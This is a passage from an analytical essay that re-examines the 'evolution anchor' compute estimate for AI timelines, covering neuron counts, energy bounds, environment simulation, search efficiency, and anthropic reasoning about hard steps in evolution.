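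Their range is a rate, so it has to be converted to a total number of operations before it can be compared with Cotra's total. The replay lasts one year, so multiplying the corrected range of 1e34 to 1e44 FLOP/s by 3.15e7 seconds gives about 3e41 to 4e51 FLOP. Without this conversion, the version that needs the least compute appears to be seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure, when it is slightly above it. The mistake is easy to make because the paper later describes the same range as a number of computations.

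The near match at the bottom is partly a coincidence. Cotra's 1e21 worms have 3e23 neurons between them, and at 1e4 FLOP/s per worm, each neuron performs about 33 operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 33 times as many neurons, each performing about one operation a second, so both calculations give a rate of 1e25 FLOP/s. With Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neuron model, the total would have been 3e44 FLOP.

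The highest figures are much less plausible. Simulating a human brain at 1.2e10 FLOP/s per neuron would take 1e21 FLOP/s, six orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central guess. So an estimate of 4e51 FLOP would be reasonable only for someone who thinks Carlsmith's guess is far too low.

*How many neurons are there?* also estimates the total for all of history, in neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). The low estimate assumes that the smallest plausible number of neurons today has stayed constant since insects appeared. The high estimate starts 540 million years ago and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals. The results are 1.1e32 and 6.8e32 neuron-years, or 1e41 and 7e41 FLOP at the worm's 33 FLOP/s per neuron. They are good support for Cotra's population and time figures, but the conversion to FLOP uses her figure for compute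 per neuron, so it cannot support that figure, which is the input most likely to be wrong.

### Estimates from sunlight

A quite different method ignores animals and starts with energy. Computation uses energy, and nearly all the energy available to life came from the Sun, so

total FLOP ≤ energy available ÷ energy per FLOP

The smallest possible value for energy per FLOP comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It concerns erasing information. Suppose that a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible pasts now lead to the same present, so the cell has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics says that total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings have to become less orderly, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is

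E = k × T × ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin.

At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3e-21 joules per bit erased, the benchmark in *Bits per Joule*. Naively applying the limit to a 32-bit operation gives about 1e-19 joules. The latest Nvidia chips use about 1e-11 joules per operation, a hundred million times as much, according to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025). A computation that never erases anything could in principle avoid the limit, but neither brains nor ordinary chips work that way.

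Ahuja and Schmidt describe how the researcher Ege Erdil used the principle to put a ceiling on evolution. He took Earth's energy budget as 4e24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, that is enough for about 1e47 bit erasures a year. He then made four deductions:

- two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two or three because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
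- four or five because real physical systems don't operate at the limit
- two or three because most of the energy never goes into evolution

That makes 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 1e36 FLOP a year, which over a billion years is 1e45.

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter ceiling. Very little sunlight powers any computation, so they assumed that the average joule reaching Earth produced fewer operations than the average joule a human uses. They therefore replaced the Landauer limit with a person's efficiency, calculated by dividing the energy used by either the whole body or the brain alone by the brain's FLOP/s. The resulting ceilings were 2e40 FLOP using the body's energy and 6e40 using the brain's, both below Cotra's 1e41. They suggested 2e40 as an improved upper bound.

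These figures are almost certainly wrong by a factor of millions. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s spends 2e-14 joules per FLOP. A body that uses 100 watts spends 1e-13. A billion years at 4e24 joules a year is 4e33 joules, so

4e33 ÷ 2e-14 = 2e47 FLOP for the brain

4e33 ÷ 1e-13 = 4e46 FLOP for the body

The likely cause is a missing conversion from years to seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt also give a figure for the pure Landauer limit, 6.19e46, which is the result of multiplying the sunlight reaching Earth, 1.73e17 watts, by a billion and dividing by 2.8e-21 joules. But a watt is a joule per second, so the billion years should be entered as 3.15e16 seconds. Using 1e9 instead makes the answer about 30 million times too small. Ahuja and Schmidt did label their published summary a draft that might not be fully fact-checked.

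The correction reverses their result. Sunlight allows far more computation than Cotra's 1e41, so it gives no reason to lower her estimate.

It also brings their method into line with Erdil's. His figures imply 1e46 to 1e48 FLOP before his last deduction, which takes off two or three orders of magnitude for energy that evolution never used. The corrected value for the brain is in the middle of his range, and the same deduction reduces it to between 2e44 and 2e45 FLOP, close to his 1e45.

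Rough ecological estimates can lower the ceiling further. Plants and algae store about a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about a tenth of that reaches the animals that eat them, and a typical animal might spend 5 percent of its energy on its nervous system. Multiplying the brain-based ceiling of 2e47 FLOP by these three fractions gives 1e42 FLOP. This estimate assumes that insects and worms compute as efficiently as people do, though nobody knows whether this is true. Still, it is within an order of magnitude of Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP and doesn't rely on counts of animals or neurons, so it is better evidence for that total than the published energy figures were.

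Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but her report gives 1e41. Alexander doesn't say where the higher number comes from. It may be Erdil's ceiling, or the match may be a coincidence. If compute grows fivefold a year, readers who take the number as Cotra's will put the date when compute reaches her anchor about six years too late. Alexander also endorses treating every animal except nematodes as a rounding error. That is true of headcounts, but arthropods and fish have roughly as many neurons in total as nematodes do.

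### Whose computation belongs in the sum

Cotra describes her 1e25 FLOP/s as the computation "our ancestors" were performing, but almost none of the animals in the count were ancestors of humans. The nematode lineage, for example, split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and humans have inherited no improvement in nematodes' nervous systems since then.

A strict count would include only the populations that our genes passed through. For the most recent stretch, suppose that 100,000 hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) were alive at any time, each with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s. Six million years is 1.9e14 seconds, so

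1e5 × 1e15 × 1.9e14 ≈ 2e34 FLOP

This is nearly seven orders of magnitude below 1e41. The assumed brain speed is high for early hominins, whose brains were about a third the size of ours, and the population is a guess. Shulman and Bostrom say only that there were fewer than 1e7 humans before agriculture. Assuming a population of 1e7 throughout would raise the total to 2e36.

Going further back adds relatively little. If 1e7 mouse-like ancestors were alive at any one time for 200 million years, and each brain performed 1e12 FLOP/s, the total would be about 6e34 FLOP. The population and brain figures are invented for illustration, but a single line of descent would need enormous populations to get anywhere near 1e41. Nearly all of Cotra's total comes from the side branches.

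Leaving out animals that seem irrelevant doesn't lower the estimate much unless the cut is severe. *How many neurons are there?* puts all vertebrates in history at 1.5e31 to 5.3e31 neuron-years. At the worm's rate per neuron, that is 2e40 to 5e40 FLOP, so removing every worm, insect and crustacean that ever lived might lower the total by less than one order of magnitude. Because a fish or mammal neuron has more synapses than a worm's, the vertebrates alone could exceed 1e41 FLOP.

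The count could also be larger. Cotra notes that she left out the forerunners of true neurons, and that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cells also process information chemically. The Santa Fe Institute says that the biosphere, measured against the sunlight it receives, computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers. Neurons alone can't account for that efficiency. Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s, divided by the roughly 1.3e17 watts that Earth absorbs, is about 1e8 operations per joule, while a chip that uses 1e-11 joules per FLOP performs 1e11. If the institute is right, chemistry inside cells must account for well over 1e28 operations a second, at least a thousand times Cotra's total. That chemistry belongs in the total only if an engineer would have to reproduce it, which is surely not true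 of most of a cell's housekeeping.

Which count to use depends on what the developer already has. The hominin figure covers only the computation evolution used to get from an ape's brain to a human's, so it suits someone who can already build the equivalent of an ape. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach 2e34 FLOP in about ten years. Someone starting from a simple net of neurons would also need the computation for the earlier stages, and wouldn't know in advance which branch would succeed. That uncertainty is the best argument for including animals that were not our ancestors, since octopuses and crows were also trials in evolution's search for intelligence.

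This argument is weaker for nematodes, most of which were never on the way to human-level intelligence. A developer rerunning evolution would presumably notice that a branch had stayed at a few hundred neurons for 100 million years and stop simulating it. But nematodes, insects and fish also ate, infected and competed with our ancestors, and a rerun that left them out would need some other source of that selection pressure.

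## Adjusting the total for environments and wasted search

The figure of 1e41 FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Engineers who reran evolution would also have to simulate the environments those nervous systems lived in, which would raise the total, but they could search much less wastefully than nature did, which would lower it. Either correction could be larger than all the uncertainty in the original estimate, and both depend on how the engineers would design the rerun.

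### The world that evolution got for free

A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, smells and touches, which depends partly on what the animal has just done. Simulating a brain usefully therefore requires simulating its surroundings too. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the anchor leaves out the compute this would take. He draws a comparison with AlphaGo, whose developers had to simulate the Go board as well as the network that played on it. The omission bothered him because he had found the anchor convincing as an upper bound.

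He gives two examples of what a world might cost. Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks, needs hardware that runs at about 5e11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer built for weather simulation runs at 6e16 FLOP/s, and it covers only the atmosphere. Over the 1e16 seconds of animal history, those rates come to 5e27 and 6e32 FLOP, which are negligible next to 1e41. (Ahuja and Schmidt put the weather simulation at 4e29 because they used an older and slower machine.)

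But one copy of Minecraft supports only a few players, and a weather model divides the air into cells far larger than any animal, so neither would work as a habitat for 1e21 worms. Sempere doesn't say how much detail a rerun would need, and he presents the two examples as part of a very wide range.

In her review of Cotra's report, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, Jennifer Lin lists three things that a rerun of evolution needs and the anchor omits: a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched, and a way to connect each brain to the environment. Making that connection means simulating at least the relevant parts of a body, such as its sense organs and limbs. Lin didn't expect the environment to delay progress, given how good virtual reality already was, but she thought that running it could take a significant share of the total compute.

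Her point about designs differs because more compute might not solve the problem. Brains have complicated loops of connections, and their wiring changes during life. If the engineers' software can't represent the designs that matter, the search will fail however long it runs. Lin suggested measuring the size of the space of designs and then working out how much computation it would take to search it, but nobody knows how to specify the space.

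### How detailed the world has to be

The most extreme estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger called Meandering Moose. It argues that neurons deserve no special place in the count. In a single lifetime, the brain is what improves, so the brain's computation is what matters. In evolution, the thing that improves is DNA, and an animal's brain affects the outcome only by affecting its survival, just as its heart and its surroundings do. The post therefore counts atoms:

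1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for everything else × 1e16 s × 1 FLOP/s per atom = 1e60 FLOP

The post prints 1e70, but its own factors multiply to 1e60, as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed.

Even 1e60 has little meaning as an estimate. It assumes one operation per atom per second, but programs that simulate molecules usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so it is too low by at least 15 orders of magnitude. But no engineer would need to track every atom. A heart affects natural selection through whether the animal lives, and a simulation can represent that with a few numbers. The post is right that evolution involved much more than neurons, but a rerun wouldn't need all of it. Its author didn't expect anyone to need that much computation, because human brains already exist as examples to build from.

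Between the extremes, the added compute depends on what gets its own share of the simulation. In Cotra's estimate, the animals together perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Using another 4e24 FLOP/s to simulate their world would raise the total by 40 percent, which is too little to matter. Defenders of the anchor calculate that this would give each ten-meter square of Earth's surface (about 5e14 square meters in all) nearly 1e12 FLOP/s, more than Minecraft needs. If only 10 billion human-sized creatures needed a detailed world, each would have 4e14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

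The same budget divided among 1e21 worms gives each only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving each worm 1e11 FLOP/s, equivalent to a modest graphics card, would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP.

| World to simulate | FLOP over 1e16 seconds |
|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5e27 |
| The atmosphere, on a weather supercomputer | 6e32 |
| Game-like physics for every ten-meter square of Earth | 4e40 |
| A graphics card for every worm | 1e48 |
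| Every atom, at one operation per second | 1e60 |

Another reply is that the simulated world could be much simpler than Earth. A rerun of evolution might consist of simple games played for an enormously long time, with most of the difficulty coming from other evolving players. Shulman and Bostrom also thought a close imitation of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. They suggested an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning more than quick reflexes or sharp eyesight, and added that a good test of an animal's ability might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole life. They ruled out giving simulated brains robot bodies in the real world to avoid simulating an environment, because the robots would have to live in real time and important steps might take millions of years.

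Cotra likewise expected environments to take much less computation than the systems trained in them. Language models have since given this view some support, because a text environment takes almost no computation and models trained mainly on text have become very capable, though the text was written by people who lived in the physical world.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Sempere's figures but gave up. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and another five on how much compute it would take to run. They also thought that using a simpler world would lose the anchor's advantage of resting on something that happened, because a forecaster who picks a smaller world with fewer animals is guessing what might be enough.

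The ceiling from sunlight, which Ege Erdil put at 1e45 FLOP, also does not limit the compute needed to simulate a world, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out.

### Why the environment could matter more later

The environment's share of the total compute may also grow over time. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a network, but not the compute needed to simulate weather or moving bodies. Suppose the brains take 1e41 FLOP and their environment takes 4e40. If better algorithms reduce the compute for the brains by a factor of a thousand, the total falls from 1.4e41 to about 4e40 FLOP, less than a fourfold reduction. Forecasters who apply the rate of progress in neural networks to the whole total will then predict too early a date for when rerunning evolution becomes feasible. Faster chips would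 help with both the brains and the environment.

A count of FLOP does not show how long a rerun of evolution would take. In Shulman and Bostrom's one-year replay of a billion years, each simulated second would last a billionth of a second. Light travels only 30 centimeters in that time, and a chip completes only a few clock cycles, which isn't enough to compute an animal's response and its effect on the world. Adding chips would let engineers simulate more animals at once, but parents would still have to be simulated before their children, so engineers would need fewer or shorter generations however much computation they had. This seriously weakens the argument that human-level AI must arrive by the time 1e41 FLOP is affordable, if that argument relies on a literal replay.

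### Where natural selection wasted effort

Much of natural selection did not help produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the contest between immune systems and parasites, which used up selection without making anything smarter. Even where intelligence helped, a larger brain needed more food and took longer to mature, and these disadvantages could outweigh the benefit. Animals that died young had little time to benefit from learning. Species also got stuck with designs that no small change could improve, and selection had no mechanism for detecting this and responding with larger changes. Mutations that had always been fatal also kept occurring.

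Population size was another source of waste. Cotra notes that the number of animals alive depends on how many their habitat can feed, and she thinks this was probably far too many for an efficient search. A rough calculation supports her. Suppose the world's 1e21 nematodes belong to a million species, with 1e15 worms in each, and any given letter of DNA mutates in about two worms per billion. Every possible one-letter change then occurs about 2 million times per generation in every species. By Haldane's estimate, a change with a 1 percent advantage needs to occur only about 50 times before it spreads. On these assumptions, the population is about 40,000 times larger than the search needs, and correcting for that alone would lower 1e41 to between 1e36 and 1e37.

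This calculation leaves out one advantage of large populations. Some improvements need two mutations that are useless separately, and the two are much more likely to occur together when there are more animals. If intelligence depended on many such combinations, the saving would be smaller.

Natural selection also judged animals by a very noisy test. A slightly better brain might produce 1 percent more young on average, while luck with weather, food and predators could easily double the number or reduce it to zero. If luck typically changes an animal's number of young by about 100 percent, the number of animals needed in each group before a 1 percent advantage stands out is roughly

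2 × (1 ÷ 0.01)² = 20,000

A test with a tenth of the noise would need only 200. As Cotra suggests, engineers could build such tests by directly measuring the behavior they want. This saving overlaps with the saving from smaller populations, because nature needed many copies of each mutation partly to overcome bad luck.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* shows how much the total depends on the size of the evolutionary rerun. A thousand generations of 10,000 individuals would take 1e31 to 1e35 FLOP. A hundred thousand generations of a million, which the post compares to the whole evolution of *Homo sapiens*, would take 1e35 to 1e39 FLOP, and a million generations of a billion would take 1e39 to 1e43. The low end of each range works out to 1e24 FLOP per individual, the compute of one human lifetime. The smallest rerun covers only recent human history, so it is relevant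 to a developer who already has something close to a human brain.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings from avoiding such waste "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", but they had no basis for estimating them. They had in mind their own compute estimates, the highest of which is about 4e51 FLOP. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's total would leave 1e16 FLOP, which a modern chip can perform in about ten seconds. Researchers have run far larger evolutionary searches without producing anything like human intelligence, so a saving that large is not credible for her total. Savings of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would leave 1e36 or 1e31 FLOP.

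### Why a gradient needs fewer trials

Engineers can go further and replace mutation and selection with gradient descent. A small example shows why this might save so much. Take a system with 1,000 parameters, each of which is 1 unit above its best value, and let the error be the sum of the squares of those distances:

L = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀² = 1,000

The slope for each parameter is 2x, which is 2 at the start. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 changes every parameter from 1 to 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the error falls to 1,000 × 0.5² = 250. The whole step takes about as much compute as three evaluations of the system.

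Now suppose the search can only make a random change and measure the resulting error. It picks one parameter, moves it up or down by 0.5, and keeps the change if the error falls. Half the moves go the wrong way, so each parameter takes two trials on average, and reaching the same error of 250 takes about 2,000 evaluations. Changing all the parameters at once doesn't help much, because the good and bad changes mostly cancel out and the single score doesn't show which were which.

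With a million parameters, the random search would need 2 million evaluations for the same improvement, while gradient descent would still need about three. Gradient descent's advantage therefore grows with the number of parameters.

Natural selection does better than this simple search because it tests many genes at once in different animals, and sex combines the successful ones. In a model by the physicist David MacKay, where each gene contributes separately to fitness, a species without sex gains about one bit of information per generation, while a species with sex can gain up to roughly the square root of its genome size in bits. For a genome of 1e8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation. Natural selection is still slow, but the 2,000-to-3 ratio in the example doesn't measure how much slower it is than gradient descent.

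The problem in the example is also easy for gradient descent, because the slope is exact and always leads towards the best answer. There may be no slope to calculate if a score arrives only after a long series of actions, or if the choice is between two different kinds of wiring.

### Measured comparisons

Engineers have tested the two approaches with a method called evolution strategies. A program makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to each, scores them all, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

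θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here ε₁ is the random change made to the first of n copies, F₁ is that copy's score, σ is the size of the changes, and α sets the size of the step. This method is already more efficient than natural selection in one respect, because it uses information from the failures as well as the successes.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, compared evolution strategies with A3C, a standard gradient-based method, on 51 Atari games. With about the same computation, evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They needed three to ten times as much play, but used about a third of the computation for the same amount of play because they didn't compute gradients. For recognizing handwritten digits, however, OpenAI reported that evolution strategies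 could be as much as 1,000 times slower than gradient descent.

The difference is in the feedback. With digits, the correct answer to every example is known, so the gradient is informative. In a game, the score may depend on hundreds of earlier moves, and a gradient method also has to estimate by trial and error which of them helped. Surviving and reproducing is much more like the game, so gradient descent might not save much compute if a developer used it on exactly the same problem as evolution's. The large savings come from using it on a different problem with much richer feedback, such as predicting the next word of a text, and they count only if solving that problem leads to the same abilities.

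More recently, Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to adjust language models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 altered copies at each step and did better than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. This didn't take the billions of trials that the small example above would suggest for so many parameters, because gradient descent had already trained the models on huge amounts of text. The models needed only a modest adjustment, and many different small changes could provide it. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch this way, using very large populations. These results show that evolutionary search can work in networks with a great many parameters, but they are weak evidence about how efficiently it could build a capable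 model from scratch.

### AlphaStar and a fraction of a second of evolution

Cotra argues more directly that developers can improve on natural selection. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat professional players after about 1e23 FLOP of training. She assumes here that our ancestors together performed 3e24 FLOP/s, though her main estimate uses 1e25. At either rate, the training run equals less than a twentieth of a second of evolution. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, she argues, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

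For at least some skills, developers need far less computation than evolution used. Because nothing evolves in a twentieth of a second, this holds even if ability does not grow in proportion to computation.

It is much harder to say how far this carries over to general intelligence. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that developers have to reproduce some critical ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new things from little experience. AlphaStar doesn't have that ability. By Cotra's count, it needed about 10,000 lifetimes of experience to master one game, while a human player learns StarCraft within one lifetime, using a brain that evolution had already supplied. AlphaStar used 18 orders of magnitude less compute than evolution's 1e41 FLOP, but only one order of magnitude less than the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime.

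The comparison also leaves out the help AlphaStar got from first imitating recorded human games and from the researchers who designed its network. StarCraft is a favorable example, since no program at the time could have handled the tasks of a mouse's life as well as a mouse does.

Today's language models are a better test because their abilities are much broader. If GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, as Greg Brockman believes, its developers used 14 orders of magnitude less compute than the evolutionary total, though some of that reduction comes from the human-written text it learned from.

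Cotra agreed that developers could improve on evolution, but she kept her central estimate at 1e41, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation. She described leaving the figure alone as an easy fudge to make up for that. Her most demanding neural-network estimate was also already about 1e38. Lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that estimate, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that assumes a less efficient search. She allowed for savings by spreading her estimate much further towards low values than high ones. Marius Hobbhahn responded to evolution's inefficiency by giving the anchor less weight.

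The second reason is about how her six estimates fit together, so it is not evidence about evolution. The first would justify 1e41 only if the undercount happened to be about as large as the savings. Smaller populations could plausibly save four orders of magnitude, and cleaner tests and gradients could save more. The upward corrections are large only if intelligence needs a detailed world with a great many separately simulated creatures, and the success of training on text makes that less likely. 1e41 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, before allowing for the possibility that Earth was lucky.

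## Allowing for the fact that we could only observe success

The figure of 1e41 FLOP comes only from Earth, where evolution's search produced intelligence. However rare such success is, all observers would find that the search had succeeded on their own planet, because planets where it failed have no observers. Because of this bias, which philosophers call an observation selection effect, Earth's history may understate how much search it normally takes to produce intelligence.

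Suppose that one suitable planet in a million produces human-level intelligence. Engineers who reran evolution would then need a million runs, on average, for each success. If every run took as much computation as Earth's, the total per success would be

1e41 FLOP ÷ 1e-6 = 1e47 FLOP

Developers would need about 3 million runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 1e47 FLOP around 2055, about nine years after reaching 1e41.

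Ahuja and Schmidt credit Ege Erdil with a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor anywhere from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. But the correction could be larger by the same reasoning. Odds of one in a trillion would add twelve orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom's "hard" scenario, with one success in 10^1000 planets, would add a thousand.

Earth may have been slower than most planets where intelligence evolved, which would justify a somewhat lower estimate. But planets where it never evolved are missing from the evidence, so the possibility that Earth was unlucky only partly supports widening the estimate in both directions.

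A better objection is that most failures might involve very little of the computation that the anchor counts. A planet where life never gets past bacteria has no nervous systems, so it adds nothing to the total. Suppose that one planet in 100,000 evolves nervous systems, and one in ten of those goes on to human-level intelligence. The overall odds are still one in a million, but the neural computation per success is only ten times Earth's, or 1e42 FLOP. The correction therefore depends on whether the unlikely steps come before or after nervous systems evolve, as well as on the overall odds.

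### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Whether people's existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading answers:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings".
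- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, the fact that you exist should lead you to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist.

In their example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

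Under SSA, you start with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms should make you think heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, you start with odds of 100 to 1 for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then shifts the odds toward heads by a factor of 100, which brings them back to even.

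Now replace the rooms with planets, and suppose that a forecaster is undecided between two hypotheses: either every suitable planet produces human-level intelligence, or one in a million does. Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, the forecaster stays undecided, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. SIA favors the first hypothesis by a million to one. The average number of Earth-sized searches per success is then

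SSA: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000,000 ≈ 500,000

SIA: (1,000,000 × 1 + 1 × 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 2

So SIA almost removes the correction, while SSA leaves the forecaster with an even chance of needing all six orders of magnitude.

SIA's conclusion rests on very little evidence about biology, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some readers to object. They calculate that even if other evidence favored the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one.

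SIA also doesn't require intelligence to be as common as possible. It favors hypotheses that predict more observers in our situation, who evolved late on an old planet and see no aliens. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would be in that situation. An advanced civilization might also simulate huge numbers of observers, so a universe with few civilizations could contain nearly as many observers as one with many. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. It rules out intelligence evolving on only one planet in 10^1000, but it is much less decisive against one in a million.

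### What the timing of evolution can show

Under SSA, the details of Earth's history matter more. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is rare, based on how late it arrived on Earth. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. If evolution typically produced intelligence much sooner, people should have found themselves on a younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, intelligence will evolve on only a few planets, often near the end of their habitable period. Carter thought the typical time was unlikely to match a star's lifetime by coincidence, so he concluded that it was far longer.

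He proposed that evolution had to get through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t / T)^n

For Earth, t is about 4.5 billion years and T about 5.6 billion.

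| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | less than one in a billion |

The economist Robin Hanson got almost the same figure, 21 percent, for seven steps. A history with dozens of hard steps is very unlikely, because intelligence would nearly always have arrived closer to the end than it did.

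But we can learn almost nothing from timing about how hard each step was. Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and an audience that hears only about successes. In every success, all the locks opened within the hour, whether they normally take ten hours or a million years. Both kinds take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the successful attempts, so the audience cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a step with odds of one in ten and a step with odds of one in a billion would leave similar fossil records. We can use the model to limit the number of lucky events, but not to show that their combined odds were better than one in a million.

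Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily but was delayed on Earth, because he found it hard to think of a reason for the delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, answer that Earth scientists can easily think of reasons. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history, and oxygen settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. People need more than half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 percent of it. A species like ours could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9 percent of the planet's history. People may have evolved late because Earth could not support them earlier.

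The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the hard-steps model predicts this fairly even spacing, but they dispute that a step must have been unlikely because we know of only one instance. Other instances may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first species to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out.

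Their example is a group of amoebas called *Paulinella*. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthesis had been acquired this way twice.

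Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, and if it was a fluke, the hard step was geological. The model still has defenders, including Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall, who argued in 2021 that the timing of evolutionary transitions suggests that intelligent life is rare. Long delays do not exclude hard steps either. Shulman and Bostrom note that waiting for oxygen would leave less time for hard steps and so tighten the limit on their number. Telescopes may eventually help to settle the dispute, since Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets.

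The dispute matters less than it seems for an estimate of compute, because four of the five candidates came before the first nervous systems. Planets that failed at those steps add no neural computation to the total. Only the origin of *Homo sapiens* falls within the 600 million years that Cotra counted.

Timing is more informative about that step. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. If evolution had five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that any particular one took 6 million years or less is

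1 − (1 − 6 million / 5.6 billion)^5 ≈ 0.5 percent

So the evolution of humans from apes was probably not a hard step that began with apes. But a hard step that became possible long before, in earlier animals, could still have finished in that period, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

They also describe a kind of luck that evolution's timing would not reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but that most early designs cannot grow into anything very intelligent. If the first design takes over and prevents others from evolving, most planets will never produce high intelligence. The few that happened to start with a good design would have histories that look just like Earth's.

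### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Other animals provide evidence about how much luck evolution needed after the first nervous systems appeared. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. People would still be here to ask how likely sonar was if no animal had evolved it. If one theory holds that sonar exists on 1 percent of planets with civilizations and another that it exists on 90 percent, then finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 90. A forecaster who began with even odds would then be about 99 percent sure of the second. The same reasoning works for intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors, but not for human intelligence.

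Several such animals have impressive abilities. Ravens plan for the future, and crows count and use tools. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do roughly what a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain can.

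These cases count as separate successes only if the abilities evolved separately. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and biologists have argued for decades over whether both groups inherited their complex brain circuits from it. The circuits look alike in adult brains but seem to come from different places in the embryo.

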